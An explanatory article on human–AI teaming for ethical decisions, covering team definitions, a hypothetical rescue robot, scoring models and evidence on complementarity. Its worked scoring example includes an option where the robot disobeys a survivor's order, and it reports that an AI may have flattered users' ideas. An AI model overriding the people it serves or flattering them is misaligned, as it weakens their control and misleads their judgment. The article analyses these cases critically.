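# Human–autonomy teaming for ethical decisions, and what an AI teammate must be able to do

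## What human–autonomy teaming is

In human–autonomy teaming, one or more people and one or more autonomous AI systems do interdependent work towards a shared goal. The AI systems act as members of the team, rather than as machines that a person operates or supervises. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study such teams in aviation, defence, healthcare and disaster response, and in many video games.

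Some of the work that people propose to share with machines in this way involves ethical decisions, which are choices where people's interests, rights or duties conflict and the chooser owes others a justification. A medic who treats one casualty before another makes such a decision, and so does a soldier who opens fire.

Human–autonomy teaming grew out of older research on people and automated systems. Some accounts date the start of that research to the 1980s, according to *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, and much of it treated technology as an aid subordinate to its user. Taylor and Reising were already discussing AI as a teammate for human operators in 1995, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's review for military purposes. The field has since grown quickly. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin,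 Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 and found a shift since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied, higher-stakes ones. But much of the evidence still comes from simulations and games. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examined 54 experiments, of which 29 used an experimental or simulated set-up and 17 used a commercial game.

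Authors use the terms human–AI, human–machine and human–agent teaming, sometimes for the same thing. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human–machine teaming from human–autonomy teaming by the machine's autonomy, which it rates as low to medium in the first and high in the second. Few authors keep to such a scheme, so a reader has to look at what the machine does in each study.

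### Automation and its supervisor

Automation is technology, such as a lift, that performs a task fixed in advance, within limits set by its designer or operator. Some automation also adjusts itself. For example, a system can take over part of the work when a physiological sign of operator overload crosses a threshold set by the designer. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review that supplies much of the field's framework, still count this as automation because the designer or operator decided beforehand when and how the system would act.

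A machine's level of automation is the amount of control or authority that people grant it for a given task. For example, software that plans an ambulance's route only displays the traffic at a low level of automation. At a higher level it proposes a route and waits for the driver to accept it, and at a still higher level it sets the route unless the driver objects. At the highest level it changes the route without asking. Parasuraman and colleagues added in 2000 that automation can apply to different kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. A machine can therefore have a high level of automation for some kinds of work and a low level for others. A rescue system might search a building without human help but leave the choice of whom to save entirely to a person.

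A highly automated system is not necessarily autonomous. A lift, for example, runs all day without an operator but does not choose where to go.

The person's job in such arrangements is supervisory control, which means setting the goals, monitoring whether the system is working normally, and stepping in when it is not. Roethlisberger and Dickson used the term in 1934 for the division of work among people in a factory, before engineers applied it to computers. The more automation a system contains and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when they must. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley named this problem the automation conundrum, and the National Academies include it among their key terms. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, treat supervisory control and teaming as the two main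 approaches to keeping AI systems under human control.

### From autopilot to wingman

Autonomy is the capacity of a system to choose its own actions and adapt to situations that its programmers did not foresee. Lyons and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with an example from flying. A pilot who engages an autopilot trusts his life to a machine that makes sophisticated decisions about stability, but he treats it as part of the controls and just sets the heading and altitude. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his wingman, the pilot who flies a second aircraft to protect his.

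A pilot's safety can depend on an autopilot or on a drone wingman. The autopilot's function is rigid, predictable and easy for him to verify. With the drone, he has to give up control and trust it to help him when he needs it. He will want to know whether it understands the threats as he does, and whether they can communicate well enough when the situation changes. Lyons and colleagues think the difference is one of kind, because people can rely on an autopilot as they rely on any tool, but close cooperation with a wingman draws on social habits that humans evolved for foraging and fighting in groups.

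The comparison is a thought experiment, and Lyons and colleagues present the theory behind it as a hypothesis. They expect human social habits to improve performance when the machine's autonomy and the interdependence are both high. Human-like appearance is a separate matter. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a seal, draws strong social responses with almost no autonomy, while an automated warehouse cart may do much of its own planning and have no social relationship with anyone. Some evidence suggests that people need more from a machine whose actions they cannot predict, though it comes from a route planner, which is very different from a wingman. In a 2020 experiment by Chien and colleagues, participants worked with a planner that proposed re-routing an uncrewed aircraft, and their compliance doubled when they could see the reason for the change.

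The line between automation and autonomy is also hard to draw. Lyons and colleagues concede that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the line lies "in the eye of the human beholder". The National Academies use autonomy in a more practical sense, to mean how independently a person or thing is operating, and they ask from whom and to do what. In that sense, a person who may act only on an order has low autonomy, while a spacecraft component that puts itself into safe mode when it detects certain conditions has high autonomy. Lyons and colleagues would class the same component as automation, because a designer fixed both the trigger and the response.

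The stricter sense of autonomy is more useful for ethical decisions. When a machine runs unattended but only carries out a rule, the moral choice belongs largely to whoever wrote the rule. It is much less clear whose choice it was when the machine selects among courses of action that nobody specified for it.

### What counts as a team

Lyons and colleagues adopt a definition from organisational psychology (Kozlowski and Bell, 2003), in which a team is two or more individuals who share at least one goal, depend on one another's tasks, interact socially, and maintain roles and boundaries, within a larger organisation that sets their objectives and limits. Interdependence is the most important of these conditions. The National Academies point out that a soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map without forming a team with any of them. Several people also do not form a team if each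 reports separately to an officer and receives separate orders.

A human–autonomy team is also part of a larger organisation, such as a military service. Lyons and colleagues infer from this that one should not expect the team to evaluate goals broadly, only to pursue its immediate goals within those of the organisation. That is a sensible limit for engineering, but it means that many of the ethical questions may already be settled, well or badly, before the team starts work.

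Published definitions of a human–autonomy team vary in strictness. The loosest, by Cuevas and colleagues (2007), covers any people and AI systems "requiring collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion". It sets no minimum level of autonomy for the machine, so a radiologist working with an image classifier might qualify.

Under O'Neill's stricter definition in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, people and autonomous agents must depend on one another in both their activity and its outcomes, work toward a common goal, and each have a distinct role as a recognised member of the team. The definition was meant to distinguish teams from automation, which earlier authors had confused, and 76 empirical studies met its criteria. Recognition is an awkward test because it makes membership depend partly on what the people think of the machine, and O'Neill acknowledges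 that the studies did not always establish whether participants saw it as a team member.

Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object that this approach relies on levels of automation and focuses on what the technology can do, at the expense of mutual support. Their own definition adds roles that adapt as the work goes on, and it requires shared mental models and trust. This comes close to counting only successful teams as teams. A rescue crew whose members distrust one another is still a crew, though a bad one, but this definition would not count people and a machine in the same condition as a team.

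Hughes and Habli sorted their 54 experiments by how the team members depended on one another, divided roles, led and communicated. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one AI system made a recommendation and one person made the final decision. In seven other studies, people and machines did the same job side by side, for example scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League*. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the studies (46%) would be excluded if a human–autonomy team had to include a machine that is more than a tool and has a distinct role. They also warn that a finding about one kind of team may not apply to another.

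### The machine's place in the team

Sycara and Lewis distinguished three roles for a machine in 2004, and Lyons and colleagues build on their scheme:

- The machine supports one member in that member's own task, as when software estimates a casualty's chances for a medic. Research on decision-support systems deals mainly with this role.
- The machine is itself a member. In one experiment an AI navigator worked with a human pilot and a human photographer on simulated reconnaissance missions.
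- The machine supports the team as a whole. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes a system that sits above the team as a coach, and applies the idea to the dialogue between two fighter pilots.

Sycara and Lewis described an "equal" team member, but a machine can be a member without having equal authority. The National Academies make this point and report general agreement that a human should be in charge of the team. People are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and they perform better when they stay engaged. Critics respond that if a human is in charge, "teammate" is the wrong word for the machine.

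None of these roles determines who makes the choice. An AI adviser recommends and a person chooses, while an AI decider chooses and a person may veto. The same triage software could be an adviser if it ranks the casualties and waits for the medic, or a decider if it sends the stretcher to the first person on its list unless the medic stops it. The medic formally has the final say in both cases, but the veto is of little use if the medic has no time to use it.

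Some planned systems would remove even the human's veto. In *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, Pflanzer and colleagues cite the In the Moment program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program set out to develop algorithms that could take over decisions in areas such as combat triage, with no human in the loop.

### Five requirements

Lyons and colleagues conclude that a human–autonomy team needs five things:

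- Agency: the machine must have the capability and the authority to act on its own decision.
- Communication: the machine must be able to exchange information with its human teammates, in a suitable form and at a suitable time.
- Shared mental models: people and machine must hold compatible knowledge of the task, the team, and each member's strengths and weaknesses, so that they can predict one another.
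- Intent: the machine must let its teammates know what goal it is pursuing, what it will do next and whose interests it serves.
- Interdependence: the work of each must need, or gain from, what the other does.

They derive the list largely from research on human teams. For example, people work better in teams when they share mental models and volunteer information before being asked. Lyons and colleagues judge that such lessons "will likely apply" to teams that include machines, but this inference needs testing separately for each requirement. The National Academies warn against assuming that a search dog or a drone must search as a person would, using the same cues. Hughes and Habli remark that one could, with some generosity, find teaming qualities in a car or a calculator, but they doubt that this would help anyone.

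Lyons and colleagues also assume that the technology performs its assigned task correctly to an acceptable degree. An engineer can check this for navigation, but people may disagree about what counts as correct in an ethical decision. A machine could therefore meet all five requirements and still make a choice its teammates find indefensible.

### A rescue case

Pflanzer and colleagues make these questions concrete with an imagined case modeled on the 2021 partial collapse of a residential building in Surfside, Florida. In the real response, military and local law enforcement personnel worked with trained search dogs and with uncrewed aircraft that required manual processing after each flight. In the imagined case, a robot works out where to search, how to reach survivors and how to get them out.

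Emergency responders send this robot into the rubble, where it finds two people. One is conscious and in severe pain, with a leg stuck under debris. The other is unconscious and bleeding from a head wound, but not trapped. The rest of the building could collapse at any moment. Two more victims lie deeper in the wreckage, but the robot has no way of knowing they are there.

The robot could amputate the trapped person's leg to free them quickly, or spend time trying to save it. It could bring both people out at once, or leave them where they are and search further in. The conscious person can consent to an amputation or refuse it, and can tell the robot what to do next, but the unconscious person can't, and nobody can ask the people the robot has not found.

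As an adviser, the robot would report what it has found, recommend a course of action and wait for a responder to choose. As a decider, it would start work, and a responder could stop it. Pflanzer and colleagues observe that life-or-death situations often leave no time for meaningful human input, which is a reason not to wait for a responder. They also ask how much say the survivor should have over an amputation. Neither arrangement settles this, because the survivor is not a member of the team.

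## How a team's ethical decision can be judged

The claim that a person and an AI decide better together than either would alone requires a standard for what counts as better. Such a standard is hard to find for the rescue robot's choice. Suppose the robot amputates the trapped person's leg and gets both survivors out, and the building then collapses on the two people it never found. Responders who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether the robot chose well.

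Experts often do not agree on the right ethical decision, and reasonable people weigh the same values differently. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, give the example of sending patients to an emergency department. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent may each accept a different number of unnecessary visits to avoid missing an emergency. A decision also cannot be judged by its outcome alone, because whoever makes it owes others a justification. If a robot amputated someone's leg without asking, its team would have to answer for that even if the patient recovered fully.

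Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a choice right. Consequentialists judge a choice by its results, deontologists by whether it respects people's rights and fulfills the chooser's duties, and virtue ethicists by the character it shows, such as courage or honesty. In the rubble case, a consequentialist would count the survivors, while a deontologist would ask whether the trapped person agreed to the amputation. Philosophers have not settled which theory is correct, so people who evaluate AI systems and teams mostly look for a standard that does not depend on the answer.

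### Agreement with a reference answer

The simplest way to judge a team is to give it cases with known answers and count how many it gets right. This works only where experts agree. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on 960 versions of medical cases. In 384 of them (40%), physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department immediately, and the main analysis left these out.

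On the remaining cases the service recognised only about 48% of the emergencies. Yamin and colleagues argue that much of this shortfall reflected values rather than poor medical knowledge. A triage recommendation combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgment of how much worse it is to miss one than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily, and medical facts can't settle that judgment. If a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the expected harms balance when the probability of an emergency is 1/(1 + *r*). The threshold for sending the patient to hospital is then about 17% if *r* is 5, and about 9% if *r* is 10. A patient with a 12% chance of an emergency should therefore stay at home if *r* is 5 and go to hospital if *r* is 10.

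Yamin and colleagues asked several language models for the probability and the recommendation separately. The models ranked the cases by urgency very well. GPT-5-mini is reportedly the model behind the service. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of true emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. However, the researchers could not reproduce the service itself, which missed more emergencies than its apparent priorities would explain.

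A system can score low against reference answers because it misread the patient or because it weighed the harms differently from the people who wrote the answers. The models' default priorities also varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model. A team that adds an AI adviser may therefore be adopting a value judgment that none of its members chose.

### Graded trade-offs

Many experiments on moral judgment allow only two answers. In the best known, participants say whether they would push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers. Their answer shows which value they put first, but not how much weight they gave the other.

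*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) uses a dilemma that allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die but almost no civilians. If A kills 4 million civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also kill fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. For example, killing 2 million civilians would save about 3 million soldiers.

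Guzmán and colleagues gave 1,745 people 21 versions of this dilemma with different numbers, and 71% chose a compromise at least once. The researchers explain this with a mental process they call the Moral Trade-Off System, which gives weights to the conflicting values and picks the available option that feels most right. The average weights shifted with the circumstances in a way that makes moral sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, civilians' lives had a weight of 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported it.

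This method can also test whether judgments are consistent, which doesn't require a right answer. Someone who picks one option when another is available shows that the first feels at least as right to them. If their later choices imply that the second feels more right, they have contradicted themselves. People who answered at random would typically contradict themselves 61 times over the 21 versions. In the version where neither group wanted the war, 71% of the participants and 59% of those who chose compromises never contradicted themselves.

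The psychologist Joshua Greene disputes what this shows about the mind. In his model, an emotional ban on harming people competes with deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits, and he argues that this does not rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that the model cannot produce compromises as consistent as these. An evaluator can use the graded scale regardless of who is right. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) used a five-option version to measure how military cadets responded to moral advice.

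Graded cases could show what weights a human–autonomy team's decisions imply, and whether those weights change for good reasons. But consistency is a weak test of ethics, because a participant who bombed every civilian in all 21 versions would pass it. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* also includes the objection that real situations have no such clear-cut trade-off between soldiers' deaths and civilians'. The rescue robot, for instance, does not know whether there is anyone else to save.

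### Agreement with trusted decision-makers

Another approach is to choose a person whose judgment others trust and ask whether the AI decides as that person would. In the Moment, the US military research program on combat triage, is based on this idea. When DARPA (2022) announced the program, its manager, Matt Turek, explained that conventional evaluation requires people to agree first on the right outcomes, and that they don't agree in difficult triage.

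The researchers describe a decision-maker by attributes, such as how strongly a medic favours saving the largest number of lives, and then set an AI system to match. In a demonstration from *ALIGN* (2025), a medic must choose between an injured thief and a less badly injured person who tried to stop the theft. The standard system treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. When the researchers set it to value moral desert highly, it treats the other person first, on the grounds that they have more "moral merit".

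Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured how closely an AI's decisions matched a person's. Participants answered a series of triage questions, and the researchers represented each person's answers as a probability distribution, to distinguish a medic who usually favoured the larger number from one who always did. They then calculated how far the AI's distribution differed from the person's. In a trial with 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, closer alignment did not significantly predict trust in the AI.

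In Cohn and colleagues' next study, alignment predicted trust for one attribute, the number of lives saved, but not for the other, patients' later quality of life. When the researchers changed how they scored the attributes, alignment predicted trust for both. They developed the new scoring in response to the disappointing result and applied it to the same data, so the later finding needs to be confirmed with new participants.

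McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report stronger results from 64 military medical personnel. They measured four attributes, including whether a medic would stay with the current patients or search for more, the same decision the rescue robot must make. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, though the correlation was modest (a little over 0.2). When choosing which AI to delegate to, they picked the aligned one over the standard one 85% of the time.

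British medics took part in a trial using the program's methods in October 2025. The researchers told them only afterwards that the "medic" they had been assessing was an AI. In March 2026, the UK defence laboratory Dstl reported in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* that the findings were still to come. Kitware, a contractor on the US program, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase of the work began in April 2025 and extends to cybersecurity.

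These experiments measure whether medics will trust and delegate to a system that shares their priorities. That is useful to know before putting such a system in a team, but medics may have priorities that they could not justify to a patient. Two of the attributes that McVay and colleagues measured are how far a medic favours patients from their own unit and patients who were not to blame for the situation. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A wounded person from outside the unit would have good reason to object to an AI that copied a medic's preference for comrades, even though that AI would score well on alignment.

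### The quality of the procedure

An evaluator can also look at how the team reached its decision. In the rescue case, the evaluator would ask whether the robot reported what it did not know, whether it told the conscious survivor about the alternatives, and whether a responder had enough time to intervene. An evaluator can answer these questions even when people disagree about whether the amputation was right.

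Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure one aspect of a team's ethical decision, meaningful human control. This means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that its acts can be traced to a person who understands them. They divide this control into subjective, normative and moral control. To assess the approach, they designed an experiment in which a human–AI team performs triage during a pandemic.

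The main difficulty with judging a decision by the procedure behind it is time. *Resource-rational contractualism* proposes that the ideal way to reach an agreement that benefits everyone might be to have them all talk, but that people rarely can, so they use shortcuts. Responders at a collapsing building, for instance, could agree on some rules before they send in the robot. A careful procedure can also lead to a bad decision, so this standard works best when the decision itself is judged too.

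### The Agent–Deed–Consequence model

Pflanzer and colleagues try to combine the three ethical theories in one calculation. Their Agent–Deed–Consequence model divides a moral judgment into the character of whoever acts (agent), the act itself (deed), and what comes of it (consequence), which correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. The AI gives each available option a score from 1 to 5 on each component. The programmer or user decides how much each component should count, and the moral value of the option is

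M = A·W<sub>A</sub> + D·W<sub>D</sub> + C·W<sub>C</sub>

where A, D and C are the scores and the three weights add up to 1. The formula can only compare options, so something else has to come up with them.

In the rescue case they compare three:

- Option 1: The robot amputates the trapped person's leg without consent and takes both survivors out. They recover, but the two people deeper in the building are never rescued.
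- Option 2: The robot amputates with consent and proposes searching for more victims. The conscious survivor orders it to take both of them out first, and it obeys. The outcome is the same as in option 1.
- Option 3: The robot amputates with consent but disobeys the order and searches on, at greater risk to the first two. It finds the other two people, and all four survive.

The table gives the scores from *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* and the totals under three sets of weights. The first two sets come from the paper, and the third shows how the weights would have to change to produce a different winner.

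| | A | D | C | M (weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | M (weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | M (weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Option 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Option 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

With the first set of weights, option 3 scores (4 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.4) = 4.4 and wins. Option 2, in which the robot obeys the survivor, scores one point higher on character, two points lower on consequences, and the same on the deed. It therefore beats option 3 only when the team gives character (W<sub>A</sub>) more than twice the weight of consequences (W<sub>C</sub>), as in the last column.

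### Problems with scoring and adding

People can inspect the weights, but the scores contain moral judgments too. Option 1 gets the same deed score as option 2, although in option 1 the robot cuts off a conscious person's leg without asking. Pflanzer and colleagues give option 1's deed a 4 because the robot was attempting the most efficient way to save both people, which is a reason about consequences. They describe their scores as arbitrary examples and provide no scale for assigning them. In a working system the AI would produce the scores, so people could set the weights carefully and still leave much of the ethical judgment to the AI.

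Pflanzer and colleagues argue that the model accommodates several ethical theories, so developers need not wait for philosophers to agree on one. A consequentialist can raise W<sub>C</sub>, a deontologist can raise W<sub>D</sub>, and a human remains responsible for the choice. This is an advantage over a system with hidden priorities. But if a deontologist put all the weight on the deed, all three options would score 4. With these scores, no choice of weights can make the lack of consent count against option 1 as a deed.

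Better scoring would fix that, but adding the scores creates another problem. Suppose the robot amputates without consent, continues searching and saves all four people, and the deed now scores only 1. With the other scores as in option 3 and the paper's second set of weights, the total is 4.0, still higher than option 2's 3.6, so the good outcome outweighs the violated right. Adding the scores also departs from the psychological theory behind the model, which predicts a positive judgment when all three components are positive and a negative one when some or all are negative.

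The consequence scores also depend on hindsight. Option 3 scores 5 because the building stayed up and there were people to find, neither of which the robot could know. Pflanzer and colleagues accept that consequences are uncertain and suggest that the AI could predict them as probabilities. Suppose a successful search scores 5 and a collapse that kills everyone scores 1. With the first set of weights and the other scores unchanged, option 3 beats option 2 only if the search has more than a 69% chance of success. The robot does not know whether anyone else is alive, so it has little basis for estimating that chance.

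With a fixed constraint, the system would first discard every option that broke it, then compare totals only among the rest. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes a similar idea, in which a moral obligation sets a minimum level for a value. Trade-offs may be acceptable above that level, but no gain in another value can make up for falling below it.

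A rule against amputating a conscious person's leg without consent would remove option 1 whatever the weights. With the paper's weights, the robot would still choose option 3 and override the survivor's order. A second rule requiring the robot to obey survivors' instructions about their own rescue would leave only option 2, and the two people deeper in the building would not be rescued. Designers would have to defend that result and decide how far the second rule extends, since the conscious survivor also gave orders on behalf of someone who could not speak. They would also have to decide how far the consent rule extends. If it covered every amputation, the robot could not remove an unconscious person's leg even to save their life.

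## When a human and an AI decide better together

The usual argument for pairing people with AI systems is that each can catch mistakes the other would make. A medic might see that a casualty is confused, for example, while software might detect a slow fall in blood pressure over an hour of readings. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People and AI systems make mistakes on different cases.
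2. The team can tell, case by case, whose judgment to follow.
3. People do follow the better judgment.
4. Therefore the team decides better than the person or the AI would alone.

All three premises have to hold in the same team. If the medic and the software miss the same casualties, good cooperation won't find them. If they miss different ones but nobody can tell which is right, the difference doesn't help. And a medic who knows the software is usually right about blood loss but overrules it anyway wastes that knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers researchers can check, such as sorting images, so it may not apply to moral judgment.

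### Improving on the person and beating the AI

Complementarity is the case in which a human and an AI together decide better than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it in terms of loss, a measure of error over a set of cases with known answers. A team achieves complementarity on those cases if

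L<sub>team</sub> < min(L<sub>human</sub>, L<sub>AI</sub>)

If loss is the share of wrong answers, the team decides better together only if it makes fewer mistakes than its more accurate member. The team could choose one member's answer, average two estimates, or reach an answer through discussion that neither member proposed at first.

Improving on the person alone is much easier. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this "human augmentation" and use "synergy" for complementarity. A nurse who is right in 70% of cases would improve by copying software that is right in 90%, without contributing anything. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why someone like this nurse should take part at all if there are no ethical or legal reasons to.

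### A worked example

Suppose a medic and a triage program each decide whether a casualty needs immediate evacuation. The medic is right in 80% of cases and the program in 85%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the medic is no more likely to be wrong when the program is wrong. Then:

- Both are right in 68% of cases (0.80 × 0.85).
- They disagree in 29%. The program is right in 17% (0.20 × 0.85) and the medic in 12% (0.80 × 0.15).
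- Both are wrong in 3% (0.20 × 0.15).

If the team accepts any answer its members agree on, its accuracy depends on *q*, the share of disagreements it settles correctly:

team accuracy (%) = 68 + 29*q*

The team beats the program only if 29*q* is more than 17, so *q* has to exceed 17/29, or about 59%. The team would settle that share of disagreements correctly by always siding with the program, so to do better it has to recognise at least some of the cases in which the medic is right. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give 82.5% accuracy overall, which beats the medic but not the program. Perfect judgment would give 97%. The team would still get the last 3% wrong, because the medic and the program agree on the wrong answer in those cases and nothing alerts the team to the error.

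Errors are often not independent. The table holds both accuracies constant and varies only how often the medic and the program are wrong together.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Disagreements the team must settle correctly to beat the program | Best possible team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29% | more than 59% | 97% |
| 10% | 15% | more than 67% | 90% |
| 15% | 5% | impossible | 85% |

In the last row, the medic is wrong wherever the program is wrong. The program is therefore right whenever they disagree, so no rule for combining their answers can beat 85%.

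The gains can disappear before the members' errors overlap completely. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules that combine two members' answers according to each member's confidence. In its statistical model, no such rule can beat the better member once the errors are correlated enough, because most of the remaining disagreements are on cases where both are close to guessing. The paper gives the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and learned the same rules of thumb. The result does not apply to teams that discuss a case and come up with a new answer.

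A more accurate AI also makes complementarity harder to achieve. If the program were right in 95% of cases and the medic still in 80%, with independent errors, the team would have to settle more than about 83% of disagreements correctly to beat the program alone. The medic would be right and the program wrong in only 4% of all cases, and the medic would have to distinguish these from the 19% in which the program was right and the medic wrong.

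The example also shows how much accuracy a team loses when people don't follow the better judgment. With the original figures, if the medic can identify the right answer in 80% of disagreements and always acts on that judgment, the team reaches 91%. If the medic instead insists on their own first answer in a random half of the disagreements, the team reaches just under 86%, barely better than the program alone.

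### Telling who is right

An obvious way to settle a disagreement is to follow whoever is more confident. This seems safest when both members are calibrated, meaning that the answers they are 80% sure of are right 80% of the time. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists calibration as one of two key conditions for complementarity.

Calibration alone is not enough, however. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning the members' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision does worse than the less accurate member in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same member. This holds for averaging the probabilities and for following the more confident member, even if both members are perfectly calibrated.

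A team member's confidence can mean something different once the other member disagrees. Suppose a program gives its answer a 90% chance of being right in each of 100 cases, and it is right in 90 of them, so it is calibrated. A medic agrees with it in 80 cases, and all of those answers are right. The program must then be right in only 10 of the 20 cases where the medic disagrees, so its 90% confidence corresponds to 50% accuracy in the cases where the team needs guidance.

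According to Peng and colleagues, other methods can succeed if the members' errors are independent, or if the team has data on how their answers relate to each other and to the truth. Nobody can guarantee that a person's errors and an AI's are independent. A hospital could collect the data from thousands of scans, but a rescue service can't easily do so for collapsed buildings, which are rare and differ from one another.

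The theorem also leaves one safe arrangement, in which one member makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. For this to be safe, the second member must be completely certain before overriding and never wrong when certain. A medic who can veto an AI's decisions resembles this arrangement, but people who feel certain are sometimes mistaken.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, try to give the decision-maker better information instead of a better rule. They define the complementary value of a piece of information as how much it can improve on the best decision possible with a recommendation alone, and they trained a language model to find information that has this value. For example, if a vision model has estimated a patient's risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, the language model searches the radiologist's report for findings that the estimate does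 not reflect. Such an adviser could help a team even if its own recommendations were no better than the medic's.

### The experimental record

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, the combinations did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

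The results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combinations did worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), though this gain could have been due to chance. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks.

It also mattered who was better at the task to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination usually did better than both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task:

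| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If errors in the hotel task were independent, participants settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, while always following the AI would have settled 69% correctly. There may also be a simpler explanation, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If they mostly kept their own answers, the team's performance would be close to that of its better member when the person was better, and far below it when the AI was better.

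These experiments mostly predate today's generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and to update the analysis as new ones appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.35). Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to *g* = −0.20.

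The evidence for that shortfall comes from only 54 experiments. The other roughly 400 didn't measure how the AI performed alone, so they can show that AI helped people, but not whether people added anything to the AI. Combinations came closer to complementarity when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

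In some decision tasks, a human and an AI do better together than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with help from a conventional planning algorithm, and some also had a language model's recommendation. People with both kinds of help scored an average of 0.534 across three versions of the task, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, a person with only the algorithm or a language model with only the algorithm. A stock manager later learns how much stock was needed, but a rescue team may never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

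### An experiment at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, professionals there spent a day developing new product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned 791 of them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Expert evaluators then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

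Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI were also the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%. But no proposals came from the AI alone, so the experiment shows that people did better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether they did better than the AI would have done alone (complementarity). The missing comparison matters more because many participants kept over three-quarters of the AI's text in their final proposals.

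Participants also had to choose the best of their five initial ideas. Pairs without AI picked the highest-rated one about 50% of the time, compared with only about 37% for pairs with AI. The pairs with AI still produced better final proposals, because the AI had raised the quality of all their ideas. The researchers suggest that these pairs chose less well because the AI may have flattered their first ideas, or because people understand an idea less deeply when they did not develop it themselves.

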